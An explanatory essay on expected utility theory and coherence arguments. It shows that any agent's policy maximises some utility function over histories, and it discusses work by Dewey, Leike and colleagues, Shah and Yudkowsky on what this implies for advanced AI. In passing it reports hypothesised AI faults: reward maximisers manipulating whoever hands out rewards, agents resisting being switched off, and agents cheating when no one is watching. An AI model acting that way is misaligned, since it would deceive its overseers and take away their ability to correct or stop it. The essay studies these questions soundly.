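# Utility functions over histories: why every agent can be called an expected utility maximiser

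## Expected utility, policies and histories

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It models an agent (a person, firm or machine) as assigning a numerical utility to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each possible action. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices have the highest probability-weighted average utility, for some utility function and some beliefs. Economists use the theory to describe buyers and investors, philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice, and since the late 2000s some writers on artificial intelligence have used it to forecast how machines more capable than humans would behave.

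The description fits more things than one might expect. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, its motors driven by a random number generator. It doesn't look after its battery or crawl to a better place to twitch. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* clarifies that the robot isn't trying to make its own twitching as likely as possible, an aim that would give it a reason to guard its power supply. The usual definitions make it hard to defend most people's first answer, that the robot maximises nothing, because the theory leaves open what utility is a function of.

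### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is whatever a utility function assigns numbers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the word "consequences" for the same thing. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. If action a leads to outcome x with probability P(x | a), and u(x) is the utility of x, then the expected utility of the action is

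EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes. The probabilities here are the agent's own degrees of belief. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the reason: the agent typically doesn't know the objective chances, so they are no help in deciding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates where utilities come from with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

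Suppose a travel agent offers either Bangkok for certain or a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The ticket has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is more than Bangkok's 0.75, so a maximiser takes the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff were only 70%, the maximiser would choose Bangkok. The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. The ticket then has expected utility 4.2, which is still more than Bangkok's 4, so the choice stays the same.

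### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The example assumed that the traveller ranks gambles by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. They took an agent who compares lotteries, with no numbers attached, and imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
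- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and it will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place, whatever the rest of the gamble contains.

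They proved that an agent's preferences obey these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. A result like this, which shows that numbers can represent a pattern of preferences, is called a representation theorem.

The proof generalises the Bangkok example. Suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one, and give them utilities 1 and 0. Continuity and the other axioms guarantee that for each outcome x there is a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how the agent ranks the lottery. After these replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain,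 and the chance of the best one is the sum of each outcome's original probability times its u(x). The agent prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

This argument starts from the agent's preferences and uses a utility function to summarise them. It doesn't require the agent to represent utilities internally or calculate with them. Bales distinguishes the claim that an agent computes expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did, and he needs only the weaker claim to predict behaviour.

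The theorem also places no restriction on what the outcomes are, because the proof treats them only as members of a set. They can be holidays, sums of money, states of the whole world at midnight, or complete records of everything the agent ever did. Anyone who applies the theorem has to choose this set first, and the axioms don't determine the choice.

The word "preference" can also be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view popular among economists, revealed preference theory, on which a preference is just a disposition to choose. On that view completeness holds automatically, since the agent will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. Completeness is then a substantive requirement, because a person might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two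 more people to live to sixty. The robot illustrates the difference, since it has dispositions to move but no one would credit it with judgments.

### Money pumps

A common argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose things it values for nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple), which is impossible.

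Suppose the agent has an apple and would pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a penny, then a pear for the quince and a penny, then an apple for the pear and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with its apple back, three pence poorer, and nothing in its preferences stops the trader from starting over. This is called a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it where it began with less money.

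Besides the cycle, the argument requires that the agent care about the penny, or about something the penny stands for, such as time spent trading. It also requires that the apple at the end count as the same outcome as the apple at the start. An agent that liked going round the cycle would have spent its penny on something it wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gives a similar example for independence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), adapting choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. If zero dollars has utility 0, the first preference requires u(1 million) to exceed 0.9 × u(5 million). The second requires 0.45 × u(5 million) to exceed 0.5 × u(1 million). Doubling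 both sides gives 0.9 × u(5 million) > u(1 million), which contradicts the first requirement, so no utility function over amounts of money allows both preferences.

Yudkowsky adds a coin and a switch to make the agent lose money. On heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it gets the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90% chance of 5 million if the switch is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent is choosing between a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of 5 million. It prefers the second, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, it faces the first choice again, prefers the certain million, and pays a second penny to move the switch back. If the coin lands heads, it has spent a penny on a switch that made no difference. Either way it ends up worse off than if it had left the switch alone, and decision theorists call such a plan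 dominated.

These demonstrations don't prove that every agent safe from money pumps maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky doesn't claim they do. In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes them as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for an actual theorem. Bales finds a definite gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent will never accept any risk of C, however tiny, for the sake of something slightly better than what it has. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on without limit. This may be strange, but each penny removes a risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. The argument for completeness is also disputed. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness works against artificial agents, while the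 philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that none does.

### Yudkowsky's coherence argument

A coherence argument starts from the threat of certain loss and draws a conclusion about what agents are like. *Coherence theorems*, on Arbital, the reference website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, gives the general form of the argument. An agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. Yudkowsky's essay extends this from orderings to probabilities and utilities, and then to machines. If we can't catch a sufficiently advanced machine going round in circles or throwing away things it wants, by default we should expect it to look to us, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximiser.

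Arbital's companion page, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, states this conclusion in its title and gives the argument for it. Violations of coherence correspond to visibly wasteful behaviour, such as spending 150 dollars on three taxi rides that end where they began. Strong and general optimisation, whether by the machine's designers, its training or the machine itself, tends to remove waste when an alternative is obvious and easy to adopt. Any violation simple enough for a human to predict is also simple enough for a highly capable agent to find and fix, so humans should not expect to predict a specific large incoherence in such an agent's behaviour.

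The word "appear" limits that slogan to failures that humans could spot, since perfect coherence would take far more computation than any real agent has. Arbital also lists ways the expectation could fail. An incoherence that never makes the agent worse off would give no one a reason to remove it. A system might also become powerful by running fixed algorithms with a great deal of computing power, while its builders kept it from modifying itself.

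An example in Yudkowsky's essay shows that the argument needs a goal as input. Robert runs a hospital with a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as he can. Unless he acts as if a life had a consistent price, someone could move the same money around and save more people. He need not have a price in mind. If he funds everything that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life, refuses everything above 600,000, and has no options in between, then prices of 510,000 and 590,000 describe his choices equally well. But the argument starts from the stipulation that Robert wants to save lives. Without it, there is no basis for calling a budget that saves fewer people mistaken or wasteful.

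Bales reconstructs the broader argument with three premises. The first is that agents who break the axioms are open to exploitation, and the second is that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable. The third, informativeness, is that knowing a system will behave as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales acknowledges that the first two premises are enough to conclude that such systems can be described as maximisers. He includes the third because an abstract model of a machine's behaviour has little point if it yields no useful predictions. The objection from histories challenges this third premise.

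### Policies and histories

Travellers and hospital administrators make a few choices among options that someone has already listed. A robot acts over and over in a world that it sees only in part, and describing it takes some notation. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which is whatever reaches its sensors, and then takes an action aₜ. Its history just before the third action is

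h₃ = o₁ a₁ o₂ a₂ o₃

and in general a history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to some point. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, so that aₜ = π(hₜ). The rule covers histories that will never occur, including those that contain actions the policy itself would not have taken.

A world state s describes the world at one moment, but not how it got there. If the robot's arm points left at noon, its position is the same whether it got there in one twitch or fifty, though the histories differ. A universe-history is a complete description of one way the world could unfold from beginning to end, including everything the agent never observes. Any of these can serve as the outcomes in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

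Someone who knows an agent's policy knows far more than someone who has only watched the agent for a while. Suppose the robot has a sensor that registers light or dark, can twitch left or right, and runs for three steps. There are 2 possible histories before its first action, 8 before its second and 32 before its third, so a policy is a table with 42 entries. One run reveals three of them. Of the 2⁴² possible tables (about 4.4 trillion), 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) are consistent with that run, whatever the robot does in it.

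An observer also cannot record all the choices that the axioms constrain. Transitivity is a condition on what the agent would choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, all at one time. Someone who sees the agent pay a penny to exchange an apple for a quince has seen only one of those choices, and the agent's history has changed by the time it receives the next offer.

Most random number generators in computers are deterministic programs that start from a stored number, the seed. Anyone who had the robot's code and its seed could therefore fill in all 42 entries before it moved. (If the randomness came from a physical source, the table would instead hold a probability for each action, written π(a | h).) Anyone with the full table could also write down a utility function over histories that the robot's twitching maximises.

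## The utility function that makes any policy optimal

Take any deterministic policy π, such as the robot's table of twitches, and suppose the agent runs for n steps. A complete history then has the form h = o₁ a₁ o₂ a₂ … oₙ aₙ. Define

U_π(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(hₜ) at every step t, and U_π(h) = 0 otherwise

where hₜ is the part of the history that comes before the action aₜ. To score a history, read it from the beginning and look up at each step what π would have done. If any action differs, the score is 0. If the history ends without a mismatch, the score is 1. This is the policy-matching utility function. The same rule applies to a run that stops early, so a robot that breaks down after two twitches still scores 1 if both twitches were the ones in its table.

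### Dewey's draft

Dewey (2011) gave this function in a draft of *Learning What to Value*, while comparing designs for machines far more capable than humans. One design was the reward maximiser, which observes a reward at every step and acts to maximise its expected total reward. An appendix to the draft, which Tyler (2011) shared with an online discussion group by 25 April, was titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". Dewey argued there that such machines typically have a reason to manipulate whoever or whatever hands out the rewards.

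Dewey's alternative was the observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser, which applies a fixed utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. He wrote that it would be convenient to find a behaviour typical of all O-maximisers too, so that he could compare the two designs, but concluded that he couldn't because every agent can be rewritten as an O-maximiser. He proved this with a construction he called trivial. Given any agent, it assigns utility 1 to a history if every action in it is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

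The passage appears to belong only to the draft, which Dewey had to shorten by four pages for a conference that August. The abstract of the published *Learning What to Value* (2011) focuses on reward-maximising agents and his proposed replacement, the value learner. A value learner doesn't know its utility function at first and learns it from evidence, which its designers have told it how to interpret. The proposal fits the draft's negative result, because if O-maximisers as a class have no typical behaviour, a designer who wants good behaviour has to get the particular utility function right.

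### Why no policy scores higher

The proof needs a description of the agent's surroundings. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far. Together with a policy ρ, it determines the probability P(h | ρ, μ) of each complete history. The expected utility of following ρ in μ is

EU(ρ) = Σₕ P(h | ρ, μ) · U_π(h)

Matching histories have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so this sum is the probability that all the agent's actions match π. An agent that follows π matches it in every history it can produce, so its expected utility is 1. Since no probability is greater than 1, no policy can do better in μ. The same argument works for any μ, so π is optimal in every environment.

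The construction also works whatever the agent believes. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in averages utility over the possibilities, and its policy gets utility 1 in each, so the average is 1. We can therefore apply the construction to the twitching robot without deciding whether it believes anything.

Next, suppose that ρ differs from π after some history h′, and that h′ occurs with probability p > 0 when the agent follows ρ. Every complete history that passes through h′ contains a mismatch and scores 0. These histories have total probability p, so EU(ρ) is at most 1 − p. Any deviation on a history that can occur therefore lowers expected utility.

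Policies that differ only on histories that never occur have the same expected utility. A history might never occur because the environment never produces a particular observation, or because the agent's own earlier actions rule it out. If the robot always twitches left first, its table still has entries for what it would do after twitching right first. Changing those entries wouldn't change the robot's actions or its expected utility.

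The construction also covers agents that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms seemed to exclude, such as the agent with cyclic preferences among fruits. Suppose it sees which two fruits are on offer at each step and picks the one it prefers. U_π assigns numbers to histories instead of fruits, and a history records both the offer and the agent's choice. Taking a quince over an apple can therefore score 1, and so can taking an apple over a pear. If the agent pays three pence to get its own apple back, U_π assigns the top score to the history in which it pays.

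Early readers of Dewey's draft disagreed about whether the constructed machine really maximises utility. One objected that it runs a copy of the original agent to find its action, labels that action with a 1, and then chooses the action it has just labelled, so the labelling contributes nothing to the choice. Another replied that a machine that assigns a utility to each available action and takes the action with the highest utility is a utility maximiser by definition.

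The complaint fairly describes the most obvious program for maximising U_π. That program has to work out what π would do to know which action scores 1, so it contains π, and a utility function written this way is about as long as the policy. But the proof shows only that π's behaviour has the highest expected utility according to U_π, which is Bales's weaker "as if" claim. This doesn't depend on how a program would choose the actions, so it would hold even for a policy that no computer could carry out.

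### The smallest case

Suppose the robot has two possible actions and two possible observations, and runs for three steps. Each step is an action followed by an observation, the order Dewey used, so a complete history is a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ a₃ o₃. Each of the six places can take two values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 complete histories.

A deterministic policy specifies one first action, a second action for each of the two possible first observations, and a third action for each of the four possible pairs of observations. The final observation comes too late to affect any action. This makes seven choices between left and right, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

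There are far fewer policies here than there are 42-entry tables, because the robot now acts before it observes and its policies depend only on observations. Such policies have no separate entries for histories in which the robot took an action its policy rules out. If the robot observed first, as it did before, there would still be 64 complete histories, but each policy of this kind would consist of 14 choices, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies.

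Let π be the policy of twitching left first, and after that twitching left if the last observation was light and right if it was dark. The table shows what π does.

| First two observations | Actions under π |
|---|---|
| light, light | left, left, left |
| light, dark | left, left, right |
| dark, light | left, right, left |
| dark, dark | left, right, right |

Each row stands for two complete histories, since the third observation can be either light or dark. U_π gives these eight histories a score of 1 and the other 56 a score of 0. The utility function for each of the other 127 policies also gives eight histories a score of 1, because there are eight possible sequences of observations and a deterministic policy produces exactly one history for each.

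Suppose the room is equally likely to be light or dark at each step. If the robot follows π, each of the eight histories has probability 1/8, so its expected utility is 8 × 1/8 = 1. A robot that always twitches left matches π only when the first two observations are both light, so it scores 1/4. If the room is light with probability 0.9 at each step, the always-left robot scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the room is always light, the always-left robot also scores 1, because the two policies differ only on histories that can't occur.

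The simplest utility function that makes π optimal is a constant one, which gives every history the same utility, say 5. Every policy then has an expected utility of 5 in every environment, so all 128 tie for best. An expected utility maximiser only has to do as well as any alternative, so every agent maximises this function. Unlike U_π, it can be defined without knowing the agent's policy. In terms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it represents an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Such an agent satisfies completeness and transitivity, and it satisfies continuity and independence trivially, because they apply only to an agent that prefers one lottery to another.

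A utility function that ties every policy makes π optimal only in a weak sense. An observer who has seen a single run of the robot can narrow the tie by giving 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to the other 63. That history settles three of the seven choices and leaves four open, so 2⁴ = 16 policies, including π, are consistent with it and tie for best. Under U_π, π beats all 127 alternatives in an environment where every sequence of observations can occur.

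### Leike and colleagues' existence proof

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used the same idea to make a different argument. They wanted to know how to create agents that behave as their users intend, a problem they say Dewey's paper was the first to treat formally. They proposed reward modelling, in which a model learns from a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour to predict which behaviour the user wants. The model's output then serves as the reward for training the agent.

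Leike and colleagues hoped that this one method could deal with a list of faults, such as resisting being switched off, causing damage unrelated to the task, and cheating when no one is watching. The method could do so only if some reward function encourages none of them, and they gave a short proof that one exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids every fault on the list. They claimed that if H is not empty, there is a reward function for which any optimal policy produces a history in H with probability 1. Their example is a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H.

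Dewey started with one policy and scored the histories it could produce, whereas Leike and colleagues started with a set H of acceptable histories. Many policies may produce only histories in H. The policy-matching function is the special case in which H contains only the histories that π produces, such as the eight in the robot example.

The special case also shows that a non-empty H isn't enough for the proof, which needs a policy that keeps the history inside H whatever the environment does. Suppose that H contained a single history, in which the light stays on throughout, and that the robot couldn't control the light. No reward function could make the robot produce that history with probability 1. When H consists of the histories that π produces, π keeps the history inside H, because H contains a matching history for every sequence of observations. Requiring such a policy is also reasonable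 for intended behaviour, since we wouldn't normally say that an agent misbehaved because the light went out.

Leike and colleagues didn't claim that the proof shows how to find the reward function. They said that in practice the reward model has to be large enough to represent the function, and has to learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly to new situations. The trained agent then has to behave closely enough to H. They noted that a lookup table would do for the reward model if there were unlimited data of the right kind. The fact that every agent fits some utility function reassured them, because it meant that the function they hoped to learn could exist, whereas Dewey saw it as an obstacle because it left him with nothing to say about O-maximisers in general.

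### Scoring each step

Shah gave the best-known version of the construction in 2018, in the course of arguing that to call an agent an expected utility maximiser says nothing about how it will behave. He didn't present the construction as new. He pointed to Leike and colleagues and thought that he had seen it somewhere earlier as well. His version scores each step separately. If the agent takes action a after history h, it gets

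U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

and its total is the sum over all the steps. An agent that follows π for three steps scores 3, and each deviation costs a point. In the small example, eight of the 64 histories score 3, another 24 score 2, another 24 score 1, and the last eight score 0.

When every run has the same length, this works as well as scoring the whole history. David Krueger, one of Leike's co-authors, pointed out that it can fail when the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts.

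Suppose that the robot's policy is to twitch left at every step, for up to three steps. Its power cable happens to lie just to its left. If its first twitch is to the left, it pulls the cable out and the run is over. If its first twitch is to the right, it moves clear of the cable, and it can then twitch in either direction without losing power. The scores are:

- Following π: the robot twitches left, scores 1 and loses power. The total is 1.
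- Deviating once: the robot twitches right and scores 0, then twitches left twice and scores 1 each time. The total is 2.

So π is not optimal for the function that Shah's rule builds from it. The problem grows with the length of the run. If the robot could run for 1,000 steps, following π would still score 1, while a single deviation at the start would score 999. A robot that maximised this sum would protect its power supply so that it could collect more points for twitching as specified, but the twitching robot does not protect its power supply.

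Krueger's remedy gives the agent 0 at every step after it deviates. In the cable example, following π still scores 1, but twitching right first now scores 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The remedy works in general because an agent that deviates after k matching steps ends up with k points, and it would have had at least k + 1 if it had followed π at that step.

The whole-history function doesn't need the remedy, because it gives 1 to a run of any length in which every action matched the policy, and 0 to any run with a mismatch. Pulling out the cable scores 1 and avoiding it scores 0. This fits Shah's answer about a random robot that breaks down. He said it must have been maximising a utility function that gave utility 1 to its breaking at that exact moment.

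The two rules also differ in whether the score depends on what π would do after the agent first departs from it. The whole-history score is settled at that first mismatch, but Shah's sum still uses π's later entries, and in the cable example the deviating robot gets both of its points from them. Krueger had asked shortly before whether a policy needs to specify actions for histories that are impossible if the agent follows it, and he connected his caveat to that question.

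Shah accepted the point and replied that he had been assuming a run that never ends, in which case either version works. Infinitely many 1s add up to infinity, so the scores need to be combined in another way. One standard method in reinforcement learning is to discount, so that a point at step t counts for γᵗ⁻¹, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, following π for ever scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and deviating only at the first step scores 9. Another standard method is to maximise the average score per step. A single deviation doesn't change this average, so π is still optimal but ties with some policies that deviate from it.

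### Policies that randomise

So far π has been deterministic. Suppose instead that the robot takes its randomness from a physical source, and that at each step it twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, look at a single step with no observations. The robot's expected utility is

0.7 × U(left) + 0.3 × U(right)

If left has utility 1 and right has utility 0, the robot's expected utility is 0.7, and always twitching left would give 1. If the utilities are the other way round, the robot's expected utility is 0.3, and always twitching right would give 1. A weighted average of two utilities can't exceed the larger one, and here it equals the larger one only if the two are the same. So the 70/30 policy is optimal only when left and right have equal utility, and then always twitching left, always twitching right and tossing a fair coin are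 also optimal.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states that expected utility is linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to actions, so at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. The same holds over many steps. A randomising policy in effect picks a deterministic policy by chance, and its expected utility is an average over the policies it might pick, so it can tie for best but can't be the only best policy.

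We can still exclude some alternatives to a randomising policy π. We can give a history the score 1 if every action in it had some chance of being chosen under π, and 0 otherwise. The policy π always scores 1, so it is optimal. If the robot could also hold still but never does under π, any history in which it holds still scores 0. But a robot that goes left 70% of the time gets the same score as one that goes left 50% of the time. If π gives every available action some chance of being chosen at every step, every history scores 1, so the utility function is constant.

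In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues say that for any policy one can engineer an objective that the policy optimises, so "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective. Their statement is broader than the claim about expected utility, because an objective can depend directly on the policy's probabilities. Their own theory replaces expected utility with free energy, which also takes into account the information an agent needs to depart from its default behaviour. The best policy by that measure is usually random. To single out the 70/30 robot with a utility function over histories, one has to change the histories instead.

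Suppose the robot gets its randomness by rolling a ten-sided die before each twitch, going left on 1 to 7 and right on 8 to 10. If we count the roll as part of what the robot observes, its policy is deterministic, because the history includes the roll and the roll determines the twitch. The policy-matching function for this policy gives 1 to a history if the robot went left after every roll of 1 to 7 and right after every roll of 8 to 10.

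The robot's own policy again has an expected utility of 1, but the alternatives no longer tie with it. Always twitching left matches the rule with probability 0.7 at each step, or 0.7³ = 0.343 over three steps. Ignoring the die and tossing a fair coin matches it with probability 0.5 at each step, or 0.125 over three.

A robot that runs on an ordinary random number generator was never an exception, because the seed determines every twitch. If the randomness is physical, such as a die roll or noise in a circuit, a universe-history includes it whether or not the robot senses it. The utility function must then treat two histories differently when they contain the same twitches in the same room and differ only in how the die fell.

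## The case that the claim is empty

Yudkowsky's coherence argument leads to the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced machine will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts this conclusion and argues that it tells us nothing about what the machine will do. His argument has two premises:

1. Every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.
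2. Not every policy is goal-directed.

It follows that an agent can be an expected utility maximiser without having goals. The same reasoning applies whenever every member of a group has one property and some members lack another. If everything in a shop costs less than ten pounds and some of it isn't food, you can't infer that an item is food from its costing less than ten pounds.

The policy-matching utility function establishes the first premise. Policies that randomise are no exception, because the premise only requires them to tie for best. The second premise depends on what "goal-directed" means. Shah leaves that to intuition and gives three examples of agents that don't seem to have goals:

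- a robot that constantly twitches
- an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter "A"
- an agent whose policy is a fixed table of random entries

If we reject the second premise and insist that these agents do have goals, such as twitching exactly as they twitch, then everything is goal-directed, and learning that a machine is goal-directed gives us no reason to worry about it. One reader suggested that a definition of goals could exclude the second example, since that example depends on what the actions are called and not on what they do. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the other two examples.

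Money-pump arguments don't rule these agents out either. A trader who labelled all his offers "Accept" could take all of the second agent's money. But this is exploitation only if the agent preferred to keep its money, and in Shah's view these agents have no preferences in the ordinary sense.

They also needn't be stupid. Shah imagines an agent that can predict how the world will develop and knows how to bring about various results, but whose knowledge has no effect on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility theory.

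Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) points to a related argument in section 6.4 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler argues that even trivial agents can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A program that answers one question and then stops can have perfectly consistent preferences among its possible answers, and reason extensively to find the best one, without having any plans for the outside world.

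### What a goal predicts

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the essay before his argument about coherence, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules. The other looks up the same move in a giant table of positions. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

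We can predict what the first program will do under the new rules by asking which moves would win. For Shah, the point of attributing a goal to something is to predict its behaviour in new circumstances. He doesn't count "follow this particular policy" as a goal, though he admits he has no theory of what counts as one.

A complete policy would specify what the agent does in histories where someone changes the rules. But an observer who doesn't already know what the agent does in those histories can't learn it from the policy-matching function, because writing down the function requires that information.

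Shah's distinction affects the familiar argument that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. He considers a function that gives some histories 1 and the rest 0, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the mistake isn't catastrophic. The worry makes more sense for a function that gets a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions of that kind lead to goal-directed behaviour, so Shah thinks the argument should be about slightly wrong goals.

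He argues only that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals, not that AI systems will lack them. He discusses elsewhere the separate claim that humans are likely to build machines with goals. AI Impacts accepts his logic but adds that systems with preferences may still be under some pressure to become more goal-directed. This reply depends on how such systems come about.

One reviewer objected that Shah had attacked a claim Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah replied that, whatever Yudkowsky intended, readers get the impression that the theorems show machines will have goals. He and the reviewer agreed that the theorems don't show this.

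Later work on AI has mostly accepted the formal point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when the outcomes are histories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly holds that coherence alone is uninformative, and that conclusions about utility maximisers typically need further assumptions. The same problem affects attempts to measure coherence. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* points out that if a coherent policy is one that does nearly as well as possible by some reward function, every policy qualifies, because a reward that depends on both state and action can reward whatever the policy does.

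The older argument is still used. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. Its utility function assigns a number to each trajectory, which is roughly a history. It emphasises the drawback that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power, but Shah's objection would apply even to an agent that had it.

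### Counting the predictions

The robot with 128 possible policies, each made up of seven choices between left and right, shows how little the claim predicts. Suppose we watch it twitch left, see that the room is light, and watch it twitch right. We now know two of the seven choices, so 2⁵ = 32 policies still fit. Then the room goes dark. The robot twitches left next under 16 of those policies and right under the other 16.

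Learning that the robot is an expected utility maximiser eliminates none of the 32 policies, because each has its own policy-matching function.

| Actions observed | Policies that fit | Of these, expected utility maximisers | Next action: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 64 / 64 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 32 / 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 16 / 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | (run over) |

The even split comes from counting each policy once, and an observer may have reasons to think some policies likelier than others. Perhaps most robots from this factory twitch the same way every time. But the claim can't change those probabilities either. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the probability of each policy by the probability that the claim would be true of a robot with that policy, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here the multiplier is always 1, so

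P(π | the robot maximises expected utility) = P(π)

for every policy π. An observer who thought there was a 90% chance of a left twitch before hearing the claim should still think so afterwards.

The claim that the robot maximises some utility function cannot turn out false, but a claim that names the function can. Suppose someone claims that the robot maximises the number of times it twitches left. Only one of the 128 policies does that, and a single twitch to the right would refute the claim. Even a policy-matching function yields precise predictions if someone writes it down before the robot moves, because it then specifies every twitch.

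A claim can also restrict the utility function without specifying it. Suppose someone says that the robot cares only about its total number of left twitches and that one total is better than all the others, but doesn't say which. If the best total is 0 or 3, only one policy is optimal. If it is 1 or 2, five policies are optimal, because the robot can make its left twitches at different points depending on what it observes. Across the four possible totals, the claim allows 12 of the 128 policies. A single run can't refute it, because whatever total the robot reaches might be the one it likes best. Two runs with different totals would refute it.

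The thing described need not be an agent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* observes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The comment agrees with Shah about the logic, but argues that an object will seem goal-directed to anyone for whom modelling it as a maximiser is a good idea. That is a narrower condition than whether it can be modelled that way.

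### The axioms in a world without chance

According to Shah, the theorem can have four axioms and still exclude no behaviour because most of the axioms are about lotteries. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows what each action leads to never faces a lottery. Continuity and independence then have nothing to apply to, so the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes.

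Suppose the robot's room is always light and the robot knows it. The history then depends only on its three twitches, so there are 2³ = 8 possible histories, and the robot's policy determines which one occurs. We can describe the robot as a maximiser by ranking that history first and the other seven below it in any order. There are 5,040 such rankings, all of them transitive.

Shah later used the same case to test arguments for catastrophe based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the theorem implied that advanced AI was dangerous, it should imply this in a deterministic universe too. There, it implies only that a machine that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and nobody would infer from this that the machine will take over the world. The danger depends on which outcomes the machine ranks highly, which the axioms do not specify.

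He suggests reading the theorem as a result about how to describe choices compactly. With 64 possible histories, there are 2,016 pairs (64 × 63 / 2), and we could describe an agent's preferences by listing its choice from each pair. If the preferences are transitive, a ranking of the 64 histories is enough. Once we add lotteries, there are infinitely many options, so no list could cover them. The theorem shows that if the agent obeys the axioms, 64 numbers still determine every choice. But each number can take any value, whatever the others are.

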